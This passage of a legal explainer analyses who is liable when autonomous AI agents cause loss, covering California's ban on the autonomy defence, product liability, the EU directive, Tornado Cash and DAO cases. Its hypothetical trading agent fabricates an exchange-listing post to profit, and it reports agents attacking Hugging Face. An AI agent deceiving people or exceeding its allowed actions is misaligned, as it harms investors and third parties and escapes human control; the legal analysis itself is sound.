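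*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to deal with AI programs' lack of intentions, both with precedents in other areas of law. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they could ignore intentions and measure conduct against an external standard, as negligence law does with the reasonable person. Where the law now requires proof that a human acted with recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the people who design, maintain and implement an AI program would have to meet a standard of reasonableness.

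Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that subjective standards exist to protect human freedom. A public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because an easier test would frighten people out of speaking. Programs have no liberty to protect and don't fear lawsuits, so this justification doesn't apply to them. Ayres and Balkin also argue that replacing a human with a program should not reduce anyone's duty of care. A firm that owes its clients the highest standard of care would still owe it if software managed their money.

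The proposal would close a gap in fraud cases, but it ascribes only foreseeable consequences, so it would not cover a truly bizarre act by an agent. It also leaves open whether negligence or strict liability should apply in a given field. Where a statute requires knowledge or intent, a court may feel unable to apply a reasonableness standard instead unless the legislature changes the text. Gervais and Nay (2026) are more selective in *The Phantom Agent*, which sets out factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat AI conduct as intentional. They too would attribute the conduct to people without making the AI a legal person.

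### Liability without fault

Strict liability would make deployers pay for harm their agents cause, however careful they had been. The case for it is strongest when nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm, because the deployer chose to take the risk and hoped to profit from it, while the injured stranger did neither. The objection is that it would also burden careful people who run useful agents, and perhaps lead careless deployers to hide their identities.

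American law has no general rule of this kind for AI. The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, is about physical harm, so a court would have to extend it a long way to cover a trading agent. French law is closer, because article 1242 of the Civil Code makes whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing liable without fault for the damage it does, although it's unsettled whether software counts as a thing. Europe has no common rule for deployers, since the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

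The table shows how each route applies to the four degrees of control and to conduct that nobody foresaw. Only negligence is clearly available in the United States today.

| Situation | Negligence | Employer's liability by analogy | Objective standards | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every payment | Was the approval careless? | Rarely needed, as the person made the decision | Rarely needed, as the person has intentions | Applies |
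| A person sets limits | Were the limits sensible? | Strong if the person also benefits | Would a reasonable person have set these limits? | Applies |
| A person can stop or alter the agent | Did they watch it and act in time? | Arguable, as the power to alter it is a form of control | Was the supervision reasonable? | Applies |
| Nobody can intervene | Was the launch careless? | Weak, as no right of control remains | Were the design and launch reasonable? | Depends on whether the rule targets deployers or current operators |
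| Nobody foresaw the conduct | Fails if the general kind of harm was unforeseeable | Survives unless the act was a frolic | Weak | Mostly survives |

The choice between routes may hardly matter when people are closely involved. *Machines Without Principals* argues that liability rules don't need rethinking when people are clearly involved in a machine's decisions, because the machine is then an instrument of people or companies that the law can already hold responsible. The routes lead to different results in the last two rows.

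### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It defines AI as machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs, which easily includes an agent with a wallet.

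The section bars defendants from arguing that the agent's own decision broke the causal chain between their conduct and the loss. They may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence of "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". Because an AI agent is not a legal person, a defendant would struggle to have a jury assign part of the blame to it, but would have less difficulty with a hacker who fed the agent false instructions.

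Plaintiffs must still prove everything they had to before, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) emphasises. The committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill found no example of a defendant successfully using the autonomy defence. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, but the final text expressly protects evidence on all three. According to *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, Senate amendments ended the opposition.

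A deployer may not plead that the agent acted on its own, but may use much the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. How much the section helps victims will depend on how strictly judges separate the two arguments. The sponsor also argued in the letter that without the law, injured people would have no recourse, because AI has no insurance or bank accounts. An agent with a wallet does control money, but the section creates no claim against that money.

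Congress may go further. Several senators from both parties have called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when others misuse the models or the models go rogue, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### What courts have decided

No reported ruling appears to have applied section 1714.46 yet, or to have decided who pays a stranger for a loss caused by an agent with its own wallet. In the closest early case, from Canada, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could buy a full-fare ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own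 actions.

In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a static page or a chatbot. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee to reach that result.

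A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court considered the summaries an expression of Google's own business activities and gave no weight to the defence that users can check for themselves. Both rulings suggest that judges are reluctant to let companies disown their software. But both defendants were large, well-known companies that had published the words under their own names, and Moffatt was a customer. Neither court had to deal with a hidden deployer or an agent that nobody could control.

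### The 500 victims and the developer

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical trading agent told it to grow its holdings and set no other rules. The agent bought a little-known token, falsely posted on X that a large exchange was about to list it, and sold as the price rose. The 500 victims bought from other holders and lost $2 million when the price collapsed.

The victims have no contract with the developer, because they never traded with the agent. If they had bought the tokens directly from it, they could have argued that the sale was the developer's own and that the false statement entitled them to cancel it, even if nobody had been careless. A fraud claim is also difficult unless the developer knew about the posts or recklessly ignored them. Ayres and Balkin's proposal isn't the law, but it would help the victims a great deal here.

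The remaining claim is negligence, probably negligent misrepresentation. The victims would have to prove that the developer launched the agent, that a reasonable developer would have expected an agent with such an instruction to mislead buyers, and that a practical precaution, such as having a person check public posts, would have prevented the misleading post. Each would also have to show that they bought because of the post. The hardest part may be persuading a court that the developer owed everyone who reads X a duty to protect them from financial loss.

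In California, the developer couldn't argue in defence that the agent had decided to lie by itself, but could still argue that the lie was unforeseeable, that the price fell for other reasons or that the victims were careless. Suppose a jury puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 20% on a third person who fed the agent the rumour and 30% on the victims for trusting an anonymous account. The victims' share reduces their award to $1.4 million. Because California makes each wrongdoer liable for all of the remaining economic loss, they could collect the whole sum from the developer. Even if a court let them take the entire $400,000 in the wallet, they would still need $1 million from the developer's other assets.

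If the developer gave up control a year before the posts, most of these claims become harder to make. The victims could not claim that the developer failed to watch the agent or switch it off during that year. The employer analogy would probably fail, since the developer no longer had a right of control when the harm occurred. California's section would still apply, because it covers anyone who developed the AI, but it would only stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy.

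The claim would then rest on the developer's decisions to launch the agent and to give up control of it. A court would judge both decisions by what a reasonable developer would have known at the time. Giving up the only means of stopping an agent that could trade and post in public, with no spending cap or expiry date, might itself be careless, and it may be the victims' best evidence. The developer would argue that later events caused the loss, such as new instructions from strangers or changes the agent had made to its own strategy. The year that passed before the harm wouldn't normally defeat the claim by itself, since time limits for suing generally run from the injury or its discovery.

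It also matters how the developer gave up control. If someone else took over the keys and the power to change the code, that person is the operator and a better defendant for any claim about supervision. If the developer sealed the keys so that nobody could use them, there is no operator. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who says this is new because for two thousand years non-human legal persons such as corporations have acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. If launching the agent and giving up control both looked reasonable at the time, the victims would probably have no claim against the developer as deployer, and would have to sue whoever built or supplied the agent's parts.

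## Claims against those who built or supplied the agent

Victims who can't find the deployer, or can't prove the deployer did anything wrong, may turn to the agent's suppliers. Suppose the hypothetical trading agent ran on a language model rented from a large AI company, built its transactions with a free toolkit and kept its key with a wallet service. The AI company and the wallet service have registered addresses and money, so they are much easier to sue than an anonymous individual. They will say they never told the agent to do anything. The obvious response is a product liability claim, which can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. Product liability works well for physical harm, such as injuries from exploding batteries, but it rarely covers lost money.

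### What makes a product defective

American product liability covers three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from the maker's design; design defects, which affect every unit; and inadequate warnings. Only manufacturing defects bring strict liability in the full sense. For a design defect, many courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. The victim must also prove that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to have bought the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders, in that case people in an oncoming car.

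A design-defect claim over Lobstar Wilde, an agent that misread its own balance after a crash, would be reasonably strong, because checking the public ledger before a large transfer would have been easy and would probably have prevented the mistake. A claim over a language model that misreads one instruction in many thousands is harder to make, because the model matches its intended design and nobody can point to an alternative model that never errs.

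Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring some model failures under strict liability. Herbosch also argues that the ordinary rules of causation still work when AI is involved. Courts have found ways to decide medical malpractice cases, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

Agents add a further difficulty because several suppliers may have contributed to one loss. For example, the model may have issued a bad command, the toolkit passed it to the wallet, and the deployer set no spending cap. Model companies are in the strongest position to avoid liability. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, another summary of American case law, the maker of a sound component isn't liable for a defective finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component and thereby caused the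 defect.

### Whether software is a product in the United States

The same Restatement, from 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough. Software fits this definition awkwardly, and courts have often treated it as a service or as information. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms, but it suggested in passing that product liability might apply to software.

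The most useful recent decision for victims came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

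Under that distinction, the trading agent's missing spending cap would be a matter of design, but the false post about an exchange listing, which is what hurt the 500 victims, looks more like expression. A claim over a free toolkit raises a separate doubt, since its author may not have distributed it commercially.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles whether software is a product by including it in the definition. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text said before a correction in May 2026. Agents released before then remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers never agreed on whether that directive covered software.

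Member states had to write the new rules into national law by 9 December, and many were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) criticised Austria's government for still having no bill before parliament on 4 December. The delay matters to victims because a directive binds states and doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. In a country that hasn't passed its new law, a victim would have to argue that judges should read the old law in line with the directive, or sue the state for its delay.

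The definition of a manufacturer includes a person who develops a product for their own use, so someone who builds a trading agent and runs it as a business in the EU is both its manufacturer and its deployer. A model that the agent reaches over the internet can count as a component, because the term includes a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the model's supplier is also liable, but has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design or in the instructions of the agent's maker.

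A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or causation where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or causal link is likely. Defendants may rebut these presumptions. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a third party who contributed to the harm, such as an attacker who exploited a flaw by feeding the agent hostile text.

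Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An AI company would surely raise it if its agent behaved in a way that nobody expected. States may depart from this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

The rules on control are less helpful to victims. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects in software that it can still update, including a failure to supply the updates needed to keep it safe. If the manufacturer gives up that ability, the court judges the product's safety as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. A manufacturer that releases an agent nobody can change therefore limits its liability to defects that existed at that moment. Victims could argue, much as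 they would in negligence, that the lack of any way to stop the agent was itself a defect.

### Who stands in for a missing manufacturer

The directive's drafters expected many manufacturers to be abroad or hard to identify. According to EUbusiness, they wanted victims always to have a business within the EU to claim against.

Suppose a company in Singapore sells a bookkeeping agent to European households, and a defect makes the agent delete its customers' photographs and files. The company is liable, but a customer in Lyon would struggle to enforce a judgment in Singapore. The customer can also claim against the importer, who first placed the agent on the EU market, or against an authorised representative, someone in the EU who holds a written mandate from the company. If there is neither, the customer can claim against the fulfilment service provider, a business that handles at least two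 of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.

If the customer can't identify any such party in the EU, they can ask a distributor, such as a reseller, to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable. The same rule applies to an online marketplace where consumers buy from traders, but only if the way it presents the product would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, supplied it.

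The rule about distributors is clever because the victim only has to identify the shop. The shop knows who supplied it, and the threat of liability gives it a reason to name them. But an agent with its own wallet may never pass through a shop. Nobody warehouses or posts a download, so there will usually be no fulfilment provider, and an anonymous developer is unlikely to have given anyone a written mandate. If that developer runs the agent from outside the EU and it harms Europeans through a blockchain, the developer may not have supplied a product to anyone. The rules therefore give victims someone within reach to claim against only where a commercial seller wanted access to European customers.

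The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, including the free part. But if an individual assembles an agent from such software and releases it as an experiment, there may be no manufacturer to sue under the directive.

### Why lost money is different

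A financial loss is "pure" when it doesn't result from an injury to the claimant's body or property. If a lorry hits a baker's van, the baker can claim for sales lost while the van is in the garage, because they result from damage to property. If the lorry blocks the only bridge to the bakery, the lost sales are pure economic loss. Courts are wary of claims for pure economic loss because one mistake can cost many people money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A trading agent's false post about a token could affect everyone who holds it.

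Like the negligence cases, American product liability law covers financial loss that results from harm to a person or to property other than the product itself. It leaves other financial loss mainly to contract law, which does not help someone who has no contract with the builder or supplier. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected a product liability claim over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves.

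The EU directive excludes pure economic loss by limiting compensation to a closed list of harms. Individuals can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to or destruction of property, unless its owner used it exclusively for professional purposes, and for destruction or corruption of data that had no professional use. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists pure economic loss among the harms that don't trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns companies and customers that the directive doesn't cover lost money.

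No court appears to have applied either set of rules to a loss that an agent caused through its own wallet, so the results below are predictions.

| Loss | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A token's price collapses after an agent's false post | No | No |
| An agent moves tokens out of a stranger's wallet | Arguable, if the court treats tokens as property | Doubtful, since moving a token neither damages nor destroys it |
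| An agent deletes the only copy of a stranger's private key | Arguable | Probably, unless the key had a professional use |
| Someone doing a task for an agent injures a bystander | Yes, if a defect caused it | Yes, if a defect caused it |

If deleting a wallet's key counts as destruction of data, the directive covers all resulting material losses, which could include every token the key controlled. A person might therefore recover $4,000 if an agent erased their key but nothing if it tricked them into spending the same sum.

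The 500 victims are in the top row, so product liability would give them nothing in either place. The directive doesn't affect other claims under national law, and two buyers of the same worthless token could get opposite results in France and Germany. French law makes anyone who causes damage through fault liable for it, and doesn't treat pure economic loss differently. German law generally requires an injury to a protected interest such as health or property, with exceptions for cases like intentional harm.

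For such people, the withdrawn AI Liability Directive was more important than the one that passed. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to ease the burden of proof in national fault-based claims, which can include claims for lost money. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. However, that act mostly regulates companies and gives victims no general right to damages.

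### What companies tell users and investors

Toolkit terms generally put losses on whoever uses the toolkit. ElizaOS is released under the MIT licence and Coinbase's AgentKit under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences provide the software without warranties and disclaim liability for damages as far as the law allows. A third party who never accepted the licence isn't bound by it. Under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer can't use contract terms to exclude liability to an injured person, but the directive doesn't apply to lost money.

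JPMorgan Chase has taken a similar position, warning on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, ActuIA reports.

Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that it could face large and unpredictable legal claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It also said it was uncertain who would be responsible and how far its contracts would protect it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the version filed on 26 October, in which the company warns of systems that "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

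Companies that sell shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, so these warnings aren't admissions. Still, a leading developer evidently doesn't assume its terms of service will protect it.

California has sued OpenAI over an attack in July 2026, when about 700 of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint of 16 November alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The case may establish what safeguards a developer owes the public, but it won't show whether a company answers for an agent that somebody else launched, because OpenAI was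 running these agents itself. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and little else of use. A private victim who sues could expect at least as much resistance to requests for information.

### Writing code and running a service: Tornado Cash

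The closest precedent for an agent that nobody controls is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new address, using the code to prove cryptographically that they made one of the deposits without revealing which. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched Tornado Cash in 2019. In May 2020 they gave up the power to change the pools, which have run by themselves since, but they continued to maintain the website through which most people used them.

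Many Tornado Cash users wanted privacy, and some were thieves. American prosecutors put the criminal proceeds at more than $1 billion, including hundreds of millions stolen by North Korean hackers. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, but an appeals court later ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction the unchangeable smart contracts. The founders faced criminal charges in two countries.

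Dutch police arrested Pertsev in Amsterdam two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev argued that the contracts ran on their own and that he couldn't stop anyone from using them. The judges replied that Tornado Cash worked exactly as its makers had designed it, and that if the makers had wanted to be able to act against abuse, they should have built that in. The judges also found that he had knowingly accepted the risk of laundering. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 the court released him with an electronic tag while he prepared his case.

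Prosecutors in New York charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Storm's lawyers argued that he had written software, which the Constitution protects as speech, and that he never held users' money. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case in 2024. She held that a business can transmit money without controlling it, and that the prosecution was aimed at conduct rather than speech.

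On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and couldn't agree on the other two. The government had by then dropped its argument that he should have registered the business, and relied instead on a part of the statute that covers transmitting funds the defendant knows to be criminal. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a new trial on the two undecided charges.

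Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He announced that the department would not bring new charges under that part of the statute over truly decentralised software whose developer has no custody or control of users' assets. This is a choice about whom to prosecute, and a later administration could reverse it.

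The evidence in New York included what Storm did after launch, such as maintaining the website and profiting from the service while he knew that thieves used it. That approach gives a fair defence to someone who publishes an agent and then has no further involvement with it. Under the Dutch court's reasoning, however, that lack of involvement would count against the developer. The court's point about building in a means of control also applies to an agent with a sealed key, but only if the developer had the state of mind that the crime requires. A developer who told an agent to grow its holdings and never imagined that it would lie probably did not.

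### Civil liability for other people's fraud: Risley v. Uniswap

Failla also heard the main civil case. Uniswap is a set of smart contracts on which anyone can trade tokens, including tokens they have just created. Nessa Risley and others bought tokens there in 2021 and 2022 that turned out to be scams. They couldn't identify the scammers, so they sued the company that had developed Uniswap, its founder and several of its investors. Victims of an agent would want to do the same if they couldn't find its deployer.

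In August 2023, Judge Failla dismissed the plaintiffs' federal securities claims, comparing the developers to the maker of a self-driving car that someone uses to rob a bank. The contracts had worked as intended, and the fraud was in the tokens that strangers had added. An appeals court upheld that dismissal in February 2025 but sent the state-law claims back to her. She dismissed those in March 2026 because providing a place where others could commit fraud did not amount to substantially assisting them.

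A company that supplies a general-purpose model or toolkit will rely heavily on *Risley*. The case is a good precedent when a human fraudster uses an agent as a tool, but a weaker one when the agent itself invented the lie, because the comparison with a bank robber using a car depends on there being a robber. If the car itself had decided to rob the bank, both its passengers and the bank would seek to hold the manufacturer responsible. Even though California bars defendants from blaming the machine, the victims would still need a duty that covers lost money, which *Risley* doesn't give them.

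### Whether developers should pay

The case for making developers liable is mostly practical. They choose what safeguards to include, they can test for common failures, and a large company can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers. They are also easier to find than many deployers. Porcaro argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and that American tort law already has a category for such activities. Porcaro notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Outsiders are unlikely to be better at tracing an agent, which is a reason to make the company that holds the logs liable.

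The main objection to holding a model's supplier liable is that it doesn't control what people build with the model. It may never learn that a customer has connected the model to a wallet, let alone what instructions the agent received. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last effect is plausible if a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes would rather run the service itself and keep the revenue. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability for deployers would deter the use of agents if people had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Strict liability could deter small developers for the same reason.

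Open-source software is the hardest case. Someone who releases a free toolkit gets almost none of the benefit it brings to others, but would have to pay for the harm. Herbosch counts this kind of mismatch among the few features of AI that do call for changes to liability law. Suing these developers would raise little money, and the threat of it would encourage them to publish anonymously. But someone building an agent that no company can switch off would also use free components, so exempting the developers of those components leaves a gap in liability where victims are least likely to find anyone else to sue.

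Victims have a better claim against a commercial supplier that still provides a service to the agent. A company that hosts the model can close the account, and a wallet service may be able to refuse to sign. If victims report the agent and the supplier keeps serving it, they can base their claim on what the supplier did once it knew, without having to prove that the model was defective. The supplier could no longer deny knowing what its customer was doing, though an American court might still refuse to compensate victims for the money they lost.

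## Suing an organisation without a leader: what the DAO cases show

Some agents have a group of token holders who can vote on what the agent does or share its profits. A victim with no good claim against a single deployer or a supplier may want to sue the group. The group may have no registered name, office or leader, and its members may argue that there is nothing to sue. American courts have heard that argument since 2022 in cases about decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that run a project or a treasury through smart contracts and token votes. These cases are the closest test so far of whether anyone must answer for software that supposedly has nobody in charge. Claimants have won most of the important rulings, but either by default or before anyone had to prove the facts.

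### The DAO and the SEC's 2017 report

The first famous DAO was called The DAO. In the spring of 2016, the German company Slock.it promoted a sale of about 1.15 billion tokens for 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Token holders would share any profits and vote on which projects to fund. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about a third of the ether. The operators of most Ethereum nodes then agreed to alter the ledger so that investors could get their money back.

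The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, published a report on the affair in July 2017. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities, so The DAO should have registered the sale or qualified for an exemption. The DAO's lack of a legal form made no difference, because the securities statutes count an unincorporated organisation as a person. The SEC decided not to bring charges, so no judge reviewed this reasoning and nobody paid a penalty.

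The SEC also found that the voters had very little power. Slock.it had chosen the curators who decided which proposals reached a vote. The proposals gave voters little information, and thousands of pseudonymous holders could hardly organise to change anything. The SEC therefore regarded the voters as investors who depended on other people's work. Plaintiffs in later cases about other DAOs have argued nearly the opposite, that people who hold and vote tokens are running a business and must pay its debts.

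### How bZx passed from a company to its token holders

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner owned bZeroX, a Delaware company that ran a trading platform, the bZx Protocol, from June 2019. The platform was a set of smart contracts that let anyone with an Ethereum wallet bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company marketed it through a website and collected fees. It also kept administrator keys that allowed it to change the code, suspend trading and move the funds in the contracts.

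On 23 August 2021 the company handed those keys to a DAO, first named bZx DAO and later Ooki DAO, whose members held the platform's governance token. Trading continued as before, but the fees now went into a treasury that token holders controlled by vote. Kistner had told members on a call that when regulators asked questions, the founders could do nothing, because "we've given it all to the community". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, later quoted this in its complaint.

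In November 2021, a thief used a phishing email to get the private keys to the platform's versions on two other blockchains and took about $55 million. A single developer still held those keys, and the DAO had not yet fully taken over that part of the platform. According to Blockworks' *CFTC Pursues First Case Against a DAO*, the theft led to a proposed class action, but the regulator left the theft out of its own case.

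The regulator's case was about registration. On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a settlement in which bZeroX, Bean and Kistner would pay $250,000, and on the same day it sued Ooki DAO as their successor (CFTC, 2022). It accused the settling parties and the DAO of essentially the same violations: offering trades that the law allows only on a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check customers' identities.

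The founders, Bean and Kistner, did not escape personal liability by handing their platform to a DAO. In its *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, the CFTC held them liable for the period before the handover because they controlled a company that broke the rules. After the handover there was no company to control, but the agency held them liable as members of the DAO who had voted their tokens, as Katten's *CFTC Warns DeFi Traders* explains.

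CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented. In a statement the agency published, she called the charges over the company's conduct ordinary and said she would have approved a settlement limited to them. She objected to using people's votes as grounds for holding them liable for a DAO's violations. According to the law firm Willkie, she argued in part that the agency had no statutory authority to do this. She also feared that such liability would discourage people from voting, including those who wanted to make a DAO obey the law.

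### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

A plaintiff has to serve the legal papers on the defendant by a method the court accepts. The CFTC could not find an address for Ooki DAO or anyone authorised to accept papers for it. So it submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website, posted a notice in the DAO's online forum and asked the court to accept this as valid service. Orrick (2022), the federal judge hearing the case in San Francisco, agreed on 3 October.

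Four amici curiae ("friends of the court"), who are not parties to a case but want to influence it, then asked the judge to reconsider. They were the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, an advocacy group called the DeFi Education Fund, and LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers. They argued that Ooki DAO was a technology and that suing it was like trying to hold the internet liable. They also argued that if it was a group of people, the CFTC should have served some of them.

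The second argument had some effect. At a hearing on 7 December, the judge learned from the CFTC that it knew of token holders who lived and did business in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022). Two of them were Bean and Kistner, with whom the agency had just settled. The judge ordered the CFTC to serve both men.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) rejected the amici's other arguments on 20 December. It first addressed capacity to be sued, which is whether the law recognises a defendant as something that can be a party to a case. California lets an unincorporated association sue and be sued in its own name, and its statute defines one as a group of two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose.

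The token holders were persons, and they held their tokens voluntarily, since they could have sold them. Their common purpose was to govern the DAO. Voting against a proposal, or not voting at all, still counted as taking part. Andreessen Horowitz cited decisions holding that street gangs are not associations because they lack a lawful purpose. The judge found the comparison poor, since running a trading platform is legal for anyone who follows the regulations.

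California courts also ask whether fairness requires them to recognise the group as an entity. The judge thought it did, because the platform was allegedly operating in violation of federal law and "someone must be responsible". He answered the argument that the DAO was only a technology by pointing to the administrator keys. He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued the company over how it used the keys, so it could also sue the token holders' organisation over how it used them.

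California's usual rule for serving an association with no designated representative requires the plaintiff to mail a copy to its last known address, but Ooki DAO had never had an address. The judge therefore turned to a fallback rule that allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". The DAO had chosen to communicate through its chat box and forum, and token holders debated proposals in the forum before voting on them. Its members had also plainly received the message, since the DAO's Twitter account discussed the lawsuit and members held a preliminary vote on how to respond. The judge described the extra service on Bean and Kistner as a "belt-and-suspenders" precaution.

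This ruling settled only that Ooki DAO could be sued and knew about the case. The judge relied on the CFTC's allegations about how the DAO worked and expressly left open whether the DAO had broken the law.

### Judgment against an empty chair

Ooki DAO missed its deadline to respond in January 2023, according to the law firm Proskauer. When a defendant doesn't respond, a court can give judgment by default if the plaintiff's properly pleaded allegations, treated as true, amount to a violation. The amici filed another brief and sent lawyers to the hearing, but they barely contested the facts and could not defend the case on the DAO's behalf.

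Before giving judgment, the judge had to find that the court had jurisdiction over the DAO. The Commodity Exchange Act allows service anywhere in the country, so the CFTC only had to show contacts with the United States as a whole. The platform was open to American users, and token holders had voted from the United States. Kistner had also worked for the DAO there, and Bean had advertised the platform on Twitter. Private victims suing for negligence would usually need to show a connection with the state where they sue, which is harder when the defendants are scattered.

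*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), issued on 8 June, gave the CFTC everything it asked for. The judge found three violations and imposed a penalty of $214,514 for each, $643,542 in total. He permanently prohibited further violations and ordered the removal of the DAO's website. He also held that the Commodity Exchange Act applies to an unincorporated association such as the DAO, which makes the decision useful to later claimants. But he declined to adopt the agency's proposed findings of fact, and no opposing party had tested the evidence. For this reason, Proskauer considers the decision's influence uncertain, though it expects lawyers to cite it often.

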